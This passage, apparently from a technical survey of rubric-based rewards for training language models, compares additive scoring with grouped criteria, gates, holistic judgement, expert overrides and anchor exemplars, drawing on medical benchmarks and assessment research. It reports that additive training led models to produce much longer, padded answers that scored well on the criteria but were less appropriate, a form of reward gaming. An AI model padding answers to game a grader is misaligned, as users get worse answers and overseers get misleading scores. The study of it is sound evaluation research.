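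In practice, the language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short description, and the judge decides whether the answer satisfies the description as a whole instead of multiplying separate verdicts. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that earns the answer no credit for the group, whatever else it contains. The clauses can cover faults that no original criterion mentioned, such as burying the main advice or recommending a needless test.

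One prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria, with a total weight of 233, into four groups:

| Group | Weight | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | No advice to seek urgent care, no advice against eating or drinking, or treating the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Only harmless explanations, no explanation of how pain can spread between regions, or a definite diagnosis |
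| Expected tests | 36 | No outline of the tests, or no CT imaging of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon, or no closing summary of the main safety message |

Under these weights, an answer that fails the emergency group can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. The group is also oddly strict, since an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital loses all 59 points if it doesn't advise against eating. A clinician reviewing these groups might well give the emergency more weight and move the advice about food elsewhere.

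### Results of regrouping in medicine

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. HealthBench's physicians agreed on these separate criteria, which were not used in training. Each trained result is an average of three runs, and lengths are in characters.

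| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
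| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Additive training raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Most of the drop came early. In repeat runs tested every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first check. With ProRubric, it was 50.3 at that check, although it too ended near 35.

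Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Because the criteria and prompts stayed the same, this is the strongest evidence that compensation causes part of the problem. ProRubric's rewritten descriptions added 1.9 points, which is less than the variation between runs. With the larger Qwen3-8B, additive training ended at 29.5 and ProRubric at 45.8. Grouping the original criteria again accounted for most of the difference.

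Changing the weights left appropriateness at about the same level as under additive scoring. The reweighted version tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and deducted a point for needless tests. The researchers tried only this set of weights, so a much heavier weight on the critical criteria might have done more.

Removing the failure clauses lowered the result in all three paired runs, by between 0.9 and 4.0 points, with an average of 2.3. The test removed only sentences that matched explicit phrases about failing, so some of the clauses' content may have remained.

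Partial credit, where the judge gave each group of criteria a mark from 0 to 3, did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring of groups. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on requiring every criterion in a group to hold. In all the better versions, no criterion earns points alone. The result for one overall score supports this reading, since the judge there read the whole checklist and gave a mark from 1 to 10.

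Partial credit would also raise the short legal answer's score from 8/15 to 12.7/15 if a judge gave its second group two marks out of three for covering everything but remedies. The polished answer would stay at 7/15 if its first group still received nothing.

Adding one criterion to every rubric also improved appropriateness. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 with additive scoring, almost as high as grouping achieved, and to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers left the criterion out of their method because it is close to what the held-out physician criteria test. Still, this result weakens their claim that the collapse remains unless the scoring rule changes.

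The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had also written ProRubric's groups, judged both measures. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62, slightly below the physicians' own 0.65 on the same scale. GPT-5.6-luna, from another company, gave much lower scores but a similar order: 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for additive training, 20.3 for ProRubric and 22.4 for the original criteria in groups. The harm from additive training and the benefit of grouping therefore appeared under both judges, but ProRubric's small lead over plain grouping appeared only under DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

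### Length and drift from the original model

The additive model's answers were almost four times as long as the untrained model's. Halving the limit on answers made them 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points, so length was probably not the main problem. In a separate comparison with both trained models limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), a judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric's answer to the additive model's in 83% of decided medical pairs.

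The researchers also tested a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as a model drifts from its starting point. The strength of the penalty is β:

| β | Additive: appropriateness | Additive: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

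At the strongest setting, both models stayed close to the untrained one in appropriateness, coverage and length. The researchers conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the model from learning. That is fair for additive scoring, but ProRubric at 0.01 looks better than this conclusion suggests. Its coverage was still 3.9 points higher than the untrained model's, its appropriateness was 6.1 points lower, and its answers averaged 4,900 characters. A developer could reasonably prefer that to ProRubric without the penalty.

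None of the rewards tested brought the model back to the 54.1 it scored before training. A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, so longer answers still tend to earn more. But the model reached 66.3 when it was trained without any reward, by imitating good answers from RubricHub, which had used its rubrics to keep the best of six attempts. This model's coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, but it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. The rubrics were evidently good enough to pick answers worth copying, even though optimising their additive score did harm.

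### Weaker effects in science and a split between judges

To compare fields, the researchers used four general criteria. An answer should deal with the main request first, fit the user's situation, avoid redundant material and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The middle columns below give the change from the untrained model. The last two show how often each judge, without a rubric, preferred the untrained model to the additive one. They exclude ties and pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

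| Field | Additive | ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | -28.9 | -15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | -11.2 | -3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | -7.1 | -0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points in the one run tested, and rewriting them one at a time recovered about two. ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5. This is probably partly because the science criteria already required substance, such as deriving a threshold energy, so an answer could gain little by naming a topic. The science rubrics were also shorter and included negative weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

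On the science answers, one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, almost always preferred the additive model, while the other, GPT-5.6-luna, usually preferred the untrained one. GPT-5.6-luna's result is less decisive than it looks because that judge gave no stable preference in 134 of 300 pairs. The additive model's answers were more complete but full of redundant material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the redundancy when asked about it separately, but still judged the completeness worth the length. The disagreement is partly about what makes a scientific answer good, which no scoring rule can settle.

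In medicine, ProRubric improves on additive training according to both judges, but whether it improves on no training depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric-trained one in 33.1% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80.2%.

Grouping can also reduce useful breadth. On *ResearchQA*, where covering many points is part of the task, ProRubric scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for additive training. ProRubric tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out niche ones.

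### When the judge gets a gate wrong

When a judge misgrades an ordinary criterion, the score changes by that criterion's weight, but misgrading a gate can wipe out the whole score. The judge that Yu, Wang and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but it got every criterion right in only 87.3% of answers, even though the answers had only about three criteria each. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right in only 60% of answers with ten criteria. Not all of those errors would trigger a gate, but each condition added to a gate gives a sound answer another chance to fail by mistake.

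The imperfect judge from the discussion of penalties catches the false deadline 70% of the time and wrongly reports it in 10% of sound answers. With the six easy mentions included, the average scores would be:

| Rule | Polished answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | 10.5/16 | 7.5/16 |
| Gate | 4.2/16 | 7.2/16 |

Unlike the penalty, the gate restores the right order on average. But under the gate, one short answer in ten scores zero, and three polished answers in ten keep all 14 points. These errors partly average out on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, but they matter much more when someone relies on the score of a single answer.

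If two judges' errors were independent, requiring both to agree before the gate closes would reduce false alarms to 1%, but it would also reduce the share of false deadlines caught from 70% to 49%. Model judges tend to share mistakes, so false alarms would probably fall by less. A gate is safest on a condition that a judge can check almost without error, such as whether an answer gives a particular date.

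### Gates that few answers pass

Gates can also hinder training. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers to that prompt receive the same reward. If a model passes a gate 1% of the time and writes eight answers per prompt, all eight fail for 92% of prompts. In ProRubric's single-group version, all the answers to a prompt received identical rewards in 63% to 66% of cases, which may explain that version's lower coverage.

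Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, measured the effect of all-or-nothing scoring on a model that generates small web applications. Before reinforcement learning, the model passed 26.85% of the tests. Training with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 for anything less raised this to only 27.00%. Training with a series of gates that gave graded credit raised it to 33.00%. An application received 0 if its code was invalid, 0.1 if it failed to run, and between 0.2 and 1.0 if it ran, depending on how well it met the rubric.

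A legal rubric could copy the pattern by giving 0 for a false deadline, 0.1 for no deadline and at least 0.2 for the right one. The polished answer would score 0. The short answer, which earns six of the eight points for everything else, would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.8. Adding a passage on remedies would raise that to 1.0 but would add nothing to the score of an answer with a false deadline. The model would still learn nothing from a prompt if every attempt gave a false deadline, so the designer would need to include easier prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

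## Holistic judgement and expert override

A gate acts only on a condition that someone has written into the rubric. Suppose another answer to the filing-deadline question gives the nine-day deadline and covers all five criteria, but tells the client to sue the wrong company. No criterion mentions the defendant, so this answer scores 10/10, against 8/10 for the short one. A lawyer who read it through would probably notice the mistake. Holistic judgement and expert override both let that lawyer influence the score.

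### An overall item, a whole-answer score and an override

The smallest change is to add an overall item to the rubric, such as "A competent lawyer could send this advice to the client." With a weight of 5, the short answer rises to 13/15 and the wrong-defendant answer gets 10/15. But the item is still one part of a sum, so other items can outweigh it. If the rubric also gives points for the six easy mentions, and only the wrong-defendant answer contains them, that answer scores 16/21 and the short answer 13/21. The overall item would need a weight above 8 to put the short answer ahead again.

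Sadler (2009) points out in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that an overall item can also count the same fault twice. An answer that omits remedies loses two points under criterion C, and the judge may then withhold credit for the overall item for the same reason.

For a whole-answer score, someone reads the answer, with or without the rubric, and gives it a single mark instead of adding up points for separate criteria. If a judge gives the wrong-defendant answer 2/10, extra mentions cannot raise that mark unless they impress the judge. But the mark does not show which fault caused it. Chen and colleagues describe explicit criteria for language models as partly a response to this problem, because early overall verdicts gave little information about why a model had succeeded or failed.

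With an expert override, the rubric still determines the scores of most answers. The judge applies the criteria, the formula produces a score, and a professional replaces that score if it is plainly wrong.

| Practice | Who decides | Evidence | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall item | The judge who marks the other criteria | The answer and the rubric | Adds its weight to the sum |
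| Whole-answer score | A person or a model judge | The answer, with or without the rubric | Replaces the sum for every answer |
| Expert override | A professional with authority to change scores | The answer, the rubric and the finished score | Replaces the score of selected answers |

Evidence for one practice does not automatically support another. An expert may give sensible overall marks and still make scores worse by changing them.

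### Sadler's case against relying on preset criteria

Sadler wrote about university work with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. Marking such work criterion by criterion had become standard, and some institutions required it. He argued, for several reasons, that a fixed list of criteria cannot include everything an expert properly considers.

Any list of criteria leaves some out. Published lists for written work usually have between six and 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from such lists and thought the collection incomplete. Some works will therefore have important features that the chosen criteria don't cover. Other features are hard for assessors to put into words because they learn to recognise them through experience.

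Criteria also affect one another. Six criteria can combine in 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and adding up separate scores ignores all of these combinations. In the legal example, the deadline is indeed nine days away, and spending a month collecting evidence is often sensible, but a client who followed both pieces of advice would miss the deadline and lose the claim.

The criteria and the rule for combining them cannot produce the right grade for every work, however carefully the marker applies them. Sadler calls this problem indeterminacy. He argues that adding criteria doesn't solve it, because the more finely a marker divides the work, the harder it is to combine the parts into an overall judgement.

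He proposes a demanding test for any list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, or a mediocre one that does well on all of them. The wrong-defendant answer shows that the legal rubric fails the second part of this test.

Sadler also describes what markers do when the total disagrees with their overall view of a work. Many adjust the marks for individual criteria until the total matches the grade they think is right. They rarely discuss this with students or colleagues because it looks like fudging. In effect, they override the rubric without leaving a record, and the marks for individual criteria no longer reliably show how well the work met each one.

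### Consistency and accountability

Sadler concedes that traditional holistic marking has serious faults. Tired or bored markers become erratic. A run of excellent essays can lower the grade of the mediocre one that follows, and markers may grow more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile. What they know about a student, including race or gender, can influence the grade. He adds that judgements on separate criteria probably suffer from some of the same faults.

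His evidence for the problems with preset criteria comes from conversations with academics, and he gives no figures for how often the problems occur. He prefers holistic marking because it could, in principle, take in everything that matters. In practice, a marker who is free to consider everything may still fail to notice that the work names the wrong company, or forgive the error because the prose is confident.

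Accountability is another difficulty. Markers who announce criteria implicitly promise students that only those criteria will count. A marker who then finds a decisive quality outside the list must either ignore it or break that promise. Benchmark designers have more freedom because they can add a criterion and rescore every answer, but they must still assure anyone comparing two models that the same standard applied to both.

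Task-specific criteria answer part of Sadler's argument. He was mainly concerned with broad qualities, such as coherence and originality, that markers interpret differently. A criterion such as "States that the deadline is nine days away" leaves little room for interpretation. But a rubric made entirely of such criteria can still omit the defendant, and it still adds up separate scores for criteria that ought to be read together.

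### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical educators have compared checklists and global ratings on the same performances. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of postgraduate training, at eight 15-minute stations where they operated on models. Two surgeons marked each station. One completed a checklist for the procedure and then a global rating scale, which asks for broad judgements of the candidate's performance. The other used only the global scale.

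The reliability of scores across stations, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.85 for global ratings alone, and 0.89 for global ratings that followed a checklist. To see whether the marks reflected expertise, Regehr and colleagues used them to predict how long each resident had trained. Checklist scores accounted for 58.4% of the variation in training level, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71.1%. The pattern was very similar when they used the marks to predict independent assessments of the finished operations.

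The result favours experts' overall judgement, and filling in a checklist first did not make that judgement significantly more reliable or valid. But length of training is an imperfect measure of skill, and a surgeon who recognises a senior resident may give a higher rating for that reason. The assessments of the finished operations make this less of a concern.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, found a sharper conflict, with experienced physicians receiving the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores. In the study, 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians each interviewed two actors playing patients. The physicians probably scored lower on the checklists because an experienced doctor can reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, while a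 checklist awards a point for each question asked. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, later analysed video recordings of interviews by groups of the same size to work out how experts and novices interview differently.

Later evidence was kinder to checklists. A systematic review of research up to early 2013 found 45 studies that had used both formats to assess health professionals in simulations. Across the 16 studies that reported it, the correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.76, so they usually ranked candidates similarly. The review also pooled three kinds of reliability:

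| Consistency of scores | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Between items on the form | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Examiners agreed with each other to about the same extent with either format. Global ratings were more consistent from station to station, which matters if the aim is to judge a candidate's general ability. Their high consistency between items could mean that the items measure one underlying skill, or that an examiner who likes a candidate marks every item up.

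Individual studies have mixed results. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, 144 residents took a two-week course and then an examination. When other raters marked videos of 22 of them, agreement on the checklist was poor, at 0.30 for whether the residents acted correctly and 0.39 for whether they acted in time. Checklist scores barely correlated with the examiners' global ratings (0.19). The global ratings correlated modestly with a separate knowledge test (0.27), but the checklist scores had no statistically significant correlation with it.

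By contrast, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, a study of simulated pediatric emergencies, found agreement between raters above 0.9 for both formats. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that both formats distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The checklist's items used a five-point scale instead of yes or no, which may explain why it did well. An examination of internal medicine residents also did not reproduce the conflict that Hodges and colleagues had found. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one of its 27 stations.

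A poor checklist can be improved rather than abandoned. In *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014), four clinicians reviewed lists of about 20 items for six cases and selected the items that helped distinguish between the possible diagnoses. In an examination of 155 medical students, the actors who played the patients completed the shorter lists more accurately (a kappa of 0.84, against 0.75 for the long lists), and there was better evidence that the scores were valid. Removing items that reward thoroughness for its own sake may recover much of what an expert's overall judgement would add.

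These findings apply only partly to language models, because asking a model for one overall mark changes both the type of scale and the type of rater. Global rating scales usually have several broad items, so they resemble a short generic rubric with graded marks more than a single verdict. The studies that most favoured these scales also used expert raters.

### Whole-answer scores from a model judge

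*Rubrics as Rewards* compared additive scoring, which it calls explicit aggregation, with a whole-answer score, which it calls implicit aggregation. For the whole-answer score, the judge sees the complete rubric, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives one mark from 1 to 10. No formula connects the criteria to the mark, so the judge can treat a single failure as decisive. However, the judge is also instructed to give lower scores to answers that violate several criteria, which encourages counting.

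The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number in science. They tested it on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. The paper's largest reported gain, 31% on HealthBench, is the improvement of implicit aggregation over a judge that gave an overall mark without seeing a rubric, so it does not measure the advantage over fixed weights.

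A separate experiment shows more clearly what a judge needs in order to give a useful overall mark. The researchers used the same HealthBench training and test prompts as in their pitfall experiment:

| What the judge saw when giving one overall mark | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also a rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
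| Also a rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Also the physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric is therefore still useful when its scores are not summed. The judge did much better with explicit criteria to consult, even when it was free to weigh them as it chose. It did about as well with model-generated criteria as with physicians' criteria, provided the model that wrote them had a good answer to work from.

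The test favours rubrics in one respect, because HealthBench scores answers by adding up criteria written by physicians. It can't detect qualities that those criteria miss, and the main argument for holistic judgement is that it finds such qualities. In addition, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the final scores in the main comparison. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this same weak judge gave mistaken credit more often as training went on, so some of the gains may not be real.

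The researchers also tested judges without training anything on their verdicts. They had a language model write a worse version of each of 3,027 physician-approved answers. Judges of every size preferred the better answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. But the worse versions were mostly vaguer, less accurate or missing information. The test did not include answers made worse by padding, which additive training tends to produce.

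Two methods described earlier also did better with an overall verdict than with summed scores. In the ProRubric study, medical answers were more appropriate when the judge gave one mark for the whole checklist. In the FORK study, the holistic-preference reward achieved a win rate close to FORK's own.

### Length, style and the overall impression

Model judges have biases, and a single overall mark gives those biases more influence. *Rubrics as Rewards* notes that models trained to predict people's preferences tend to rely on length and formatting. In RubricBench, where many of the worse answers were longer or better formatted, two judges scored below chance when they had no rubric.

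Criteria about specific content limit this bias, because attractive headings have little influence on a judge checking for a nine-day deadline, but a long answer can still earn more points. Length can therefore raise both a summed score, which counts what the answer includes, and an overall verdict, which reflects the judge's impression of it.

Instructions can reduce the bias but can also introduce a different one, and the FORK results depended heavily on the judge's prompt. A designer who drops the rubric still decides what counts, but that decision is now in the judge's instructions, where it is harder to inspect than in a list of weights.

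### Blind comparisons by professionals

In OpenAI's GDPval, human experts make the overall judgement. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product made by a person. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good.

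The design avoids several problems with a summed score. The expert can notice a mistake that nobody listed and treat it as decisive. Blinding keeps the expert's opinion of a particular company, or of AI in general, out of the verdict, unless the writing reveals its source. Comparing two finished products is also closer to how a manager would choose between them.

The measure is still noisy. OpenAI reported that two experts agreed on about 71% of comparisons, and an automated judge agreed with the experts on about 66%. Good appearance also seems to have helped models win comparisons. In the first results, published in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Good layout is part of professional work, especially in a slide deck, but an expert's preference alone does not show how much it depended on layout.

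GDPval's blind comparisons are whole-answer judgements and not overrides, because the experts aren't correcting a score that already exists.

### Experts against formulas

The strongest evidence against override comes from psychology. For decades, researchers have compared predictions that experts make by weighing up a case (clinical judgement) with predictions that a fixed formula makes from the same kind of information (mechanical judgement).

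*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of studies, while the experts clearly won in 6% to 16%. Formulas kept their advantage even when the experts were experienced. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in hiring. Predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with actual performance when a formula combined the information about applicants, and at 0.28 when experts did, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations.

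One reason is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas a person may weigh it differently from day to day. Sadler, reviewing the older research, notes that replacing a formula's calculated weights with equal or even random ones sometimes made it only slightly less accurate. A rubric designer might conclude that applying weights consistently matters more than choosing exactly the right ones.

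Override lets a formula handle routine cases while an expert steps in for exceptions, but experts tend to see exceptions where there are none. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book started much of this research, gave a famous example of a real exception. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

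Many prison and probation services use a questionnaire to score how likely someone is to reoffend, and let staff override the resulting risk level. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that staff in Ontario used overrides mainly to raise the risk level, especially for people convicted of sexual offences. The changed levels predicted reoffending less accurately than the original scores. Guay and Parent (2018) found that overrides reduced accuracy in Quebec too.

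When staff move a person to a higher risk level, closer supervision may prevent that person from reoffending and make a sound override look mistaken, a complication that grading does not share. Even so, the studies do not support the idea that professionals improve a score whenever they feel strongly that it is wrong.

### How far grading resembles prediction

Sadler argues that little of this research applies directly to grading. Its formulas combine measured facts, such as age or number of previous convictions, whereas a mark for coherence is itself a judgement. Researchers can calculate the best weights for predicting reoffending, but people choose the weights in a rubric. Most importantly, researchers can eventually check whether a person reoffended, while no later event shows what grade an essay should have received.

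Without an outcome to check against, nobody can show that the rubric's score is correct or that the expert's correction improves on it. Some professional work can be partly checked. For example, a court will reject a claim filed after the deadline, and a drug dose is either within the safe range or not.

The research on consistency carries over more easily, because it does not depend on an outcome. In the 1968 study of law professors, one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58. A standard formula estimates how reliability improves when several graders' marks are averaged:

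reliability of n graders = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader. The formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for two professors and 0.81 for three. For 17, it gives 0.96, which matches the study's figure. One professional's override can therefore replace a repeatable score with a much less repeatable opinion.

The research comparing experts with formulas also concerns only how to combine information. Experts can still supply that information, as when a lawyer decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Nor does the research show that adding points is better than other mechanical rules, such as a gate that gives zero to any answer with a false deadline.

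This suggests limiting overrides to cases where an expert supplies a fact that the rubric never used. Noticing that the client would be suing the wrong company is a real broken-leg case. An expert who thinks the passage on remedies deserves three points instead of two is only combining the same information differently, which the evidence suggests people do badly.

None of these studies had experts change finished rubric scores and then checked the changes against an independent standard, so the evidence on this use of override is indirect. In a fairly simple direct test, experts would override the scores for a set of answers, and a separate panel, without seeing either set of scores, would compare pairs of answers whose order the overrides had reversed. If the panel agreed with the overrides clearly more than half the time, the experts would have improved the ranking.

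### When an override improves the scores

Even a careful expert's overrides can do harm if most of the scores are already right. Suppose a rubric produces badly wrong scores for 100 of 1,000 answers. An expert corrects 70% of those scores but also changes 10% of the 900 sound ones for the worse. That fixes 70 scores and spoils 90, so the number of wrong scores rises from 100 to 120.

The expert does better by reading only answers with a warning sign. One such sign is a large gap between the rubric score and a separate whole-answer score. In clinical examinations, Pell, Homer and Fuller, in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, studied the same kind of gap as part of checking the quality of individual stations. Suppose this method picks out 200 of the 1,000 answers, including 60 of the 100 that the rubric misjudged:

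| Who reads the answers (invented figures) | Scores corrected | Scores spoiled | Wrong scores left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One expert, all 1,000 | 70 | 90 | 120 |
| One expert, 200 selected | 42 | 14 | 72 |
| Two experts who must agree, all 1,000 | 49 | 9 | 60 |
| Two experts who must agree, 200 selected | 29 | 1 | 72 |

Requiring a second expert to agree to an override helps most when the rubric is usually right, because there are more correct scores to protect. On the selected answers, it leaves the number of wrong scores unchanged but almost eliminates cases where an expert replaces a correct score with a wrong one. That may still be worthwhile, since people will find it harder to forgive an expert who ruined a correct score than one who left a wrong score alone. The figures assume that the two experts make independent mistakes. Lawyers with the same training will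 share some mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

Selecting answers by the gap between their scores can also miss errors. If the whole-answer judge overlooks the wrong defendant too, both scores will be high and nobody will read the answer. Experts should therefore read a small random sample as well.

### A procedure for overrides

The evidence supports a narrow power to override, with a record of each use:

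1. **Read before seeing the score.** The expert reads the answer without knowing its rubric score or which model wrote it, and notes a verdict. This makes it harder for the score to shape the expert's opinion.
2. **State a permitted ground.** There are two. Either the answer has a serious fault that no criterion covers, or the rubric denies credit to a sound approach that its author did not foresee. A different view of the weights is not enough, and neither is a dislike of the style.
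3. **Write down the reason.** The expert identifies the passage and explains what would happen to the client. For example: "Names the parent company as defendant. The contract is with the subsidiary, so the claim would fail."
4. **Ask a second expert.** This person reads the answer without seeing the first expert's reason. The score changes only if both find the same problem. The record keeps the old score beside the new one.
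5. **Turn recurring reasons into criteria.** If the same fault appears in several answers, the author adds a criterion for it and the judge rescores every answer from every model.

If the judge has simply misread the answer, the expert corrects the verdict on the affected criterion and lets the formula recalculate the total, so no override is necessary.

Experts should be able to use an override to raise a score as well as lower it. For example, if a sound plan loses points because it includes only three of the four recommended steps in PRBench's liquidity rubric, a treasurer could restore those points.

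The final step answers the objection about accountability, because a new criterion applies to everyone. After the author adds "Identifies the subsidiary as the defendant," an expert no longer has to catch that mistake by hand. The new criterion may need a heavy weight or a gate. The author should also track whether overrides tend to raise or lower scores. Nearly all the Ontario overrides went in one direction, raising risk levels. If nearly all of a rubric's overrides lower scores, either the rubric is too generous or the experts are too severe, and a new panel should review a sample.

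Experts can't review every answer the model produces during training, but they can read a sample at intervals, record what they would have overridden, and revise the rubric before training continues. Their judgement then reaches the model through the new criteria, which the judge can apply to every later answer.

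## Anchor exemplars

An expert can turn some reasons for an override into a criterion, such as naming the right defendant, but others are harder to put into words. Criterion D in the filing-deadline rubric gives two points to an answer that notes weak evidence, but lawyers may disagree about how plainly it must do so. One might accept "you may want to look for more documents," while another might require something like "you could lose with what you have now." The rubric's author can settle this by showing judges one answer that earns the points and one that doesn't, each marked with the agreed verdict. These sample answers are called anchor exemplars, or anchors.

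### What an example adds to a description

Sadler argued for exemplars in 1987, two decades before his critique of preset criteria. He defined them as key examples "typical of designated levels of quality or competence" (quoted in Grainger et al., 2018, *Are Assessment Exemplars Useful?*).

Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, explains why descriptions alone are not enough. A criterion is sharp if a work either meets it or doesn't, and fuzzy if there is a continuous range in between. "States that the deadline is nine days away" is sharp. "Explains the weaknesses in the evidence adequately" is fuzzy, because what counts as adequate differs between a letter to a worried client and a memo to a senior partner. A longer definition rarely helps, since it will contain more words like "adequately." An anchor lets the judge ask instead whether the work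 explains the weaknesses at least as clearly as the example does.

An anchor can also show judges how one part of an answer undermines another, even if no criterion describes the conflict.

But an example is also ambiguous without an explanation. A judge who knows only that the short answer earned 8/10 can't tell whether the score reflects the deadline, the plain tone or the brevity. Sadler therefore recommended using exemplars together with written descriptions.

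### How examination boards make anchors

Practice varies between boards, but the process usually has six steps:

1. **Collect real answers.** Staff gather candidates' answers from a trial or from the first scripts to arrive, covering the full range of quality.
2. **Score and discuss them.** Experienced examiners score each answer independently, then meet to discuss their differences. US boards call this range-finding.
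3. **Choose the anchors.** The examiners pick a clear case for each score level and borderline cases on either side of each boundary.
4. **Write down the reasons.** A note on each anchor connects the score to particular passages and to the wording of the rubric.
5. **Train the judges.** Judges study the anchors, then score practice answers and compare their scores with the agreed ones.
6. **Check for drift.** During live marking, supervisors mix in answers that experts have already scored. If a judge's scores begin to differ from the agreed ones, the supervisor retrains the judge and may have the recent work marked again.

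Each scorer for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US test of school pupils, receives the question, the scoring guide, anchor papers, practice sets and qualifying sets, according to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008). The trainer reads the question and the description of every score level aloud before anyone looks at an anchor. In England and Wales, the principal examiner for a school-leaving paper trains the other examiners on scripts from that year's exam, a few days after candidates sit it. The examiners then mark more scripts at home to show that they can apply the standard.

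Boards can also choose anchors statistically. In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) needed five example texts for judging letters by Dutch primary-school pupils. They used scores from juries of three independent raters to find texts at the average and at one and two standard deviations above and below it. At each level, they chose the most representative text on which the jury had agreed closely and wrote a note explaining why it belonged there.

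Choosing texts on which raters agree leaves out borderline cases, where judges need the most help. Good exemplars for a rubric that a language model will apply are the kinds of near miss that Mahmoud and colleagues found judges crediting by mistake. In the filing-deadline example, an answer that names only two of the claim's four elements would be a near miss.

Developers who use a model as a judge need to check for drift, because a new version of the model or a small change to the prompt can shift its verdicts. In rubric-based training, the answers being judged also change, so developers have to keep adding newly scored answers to the anchor set.

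### Agreement among human markers

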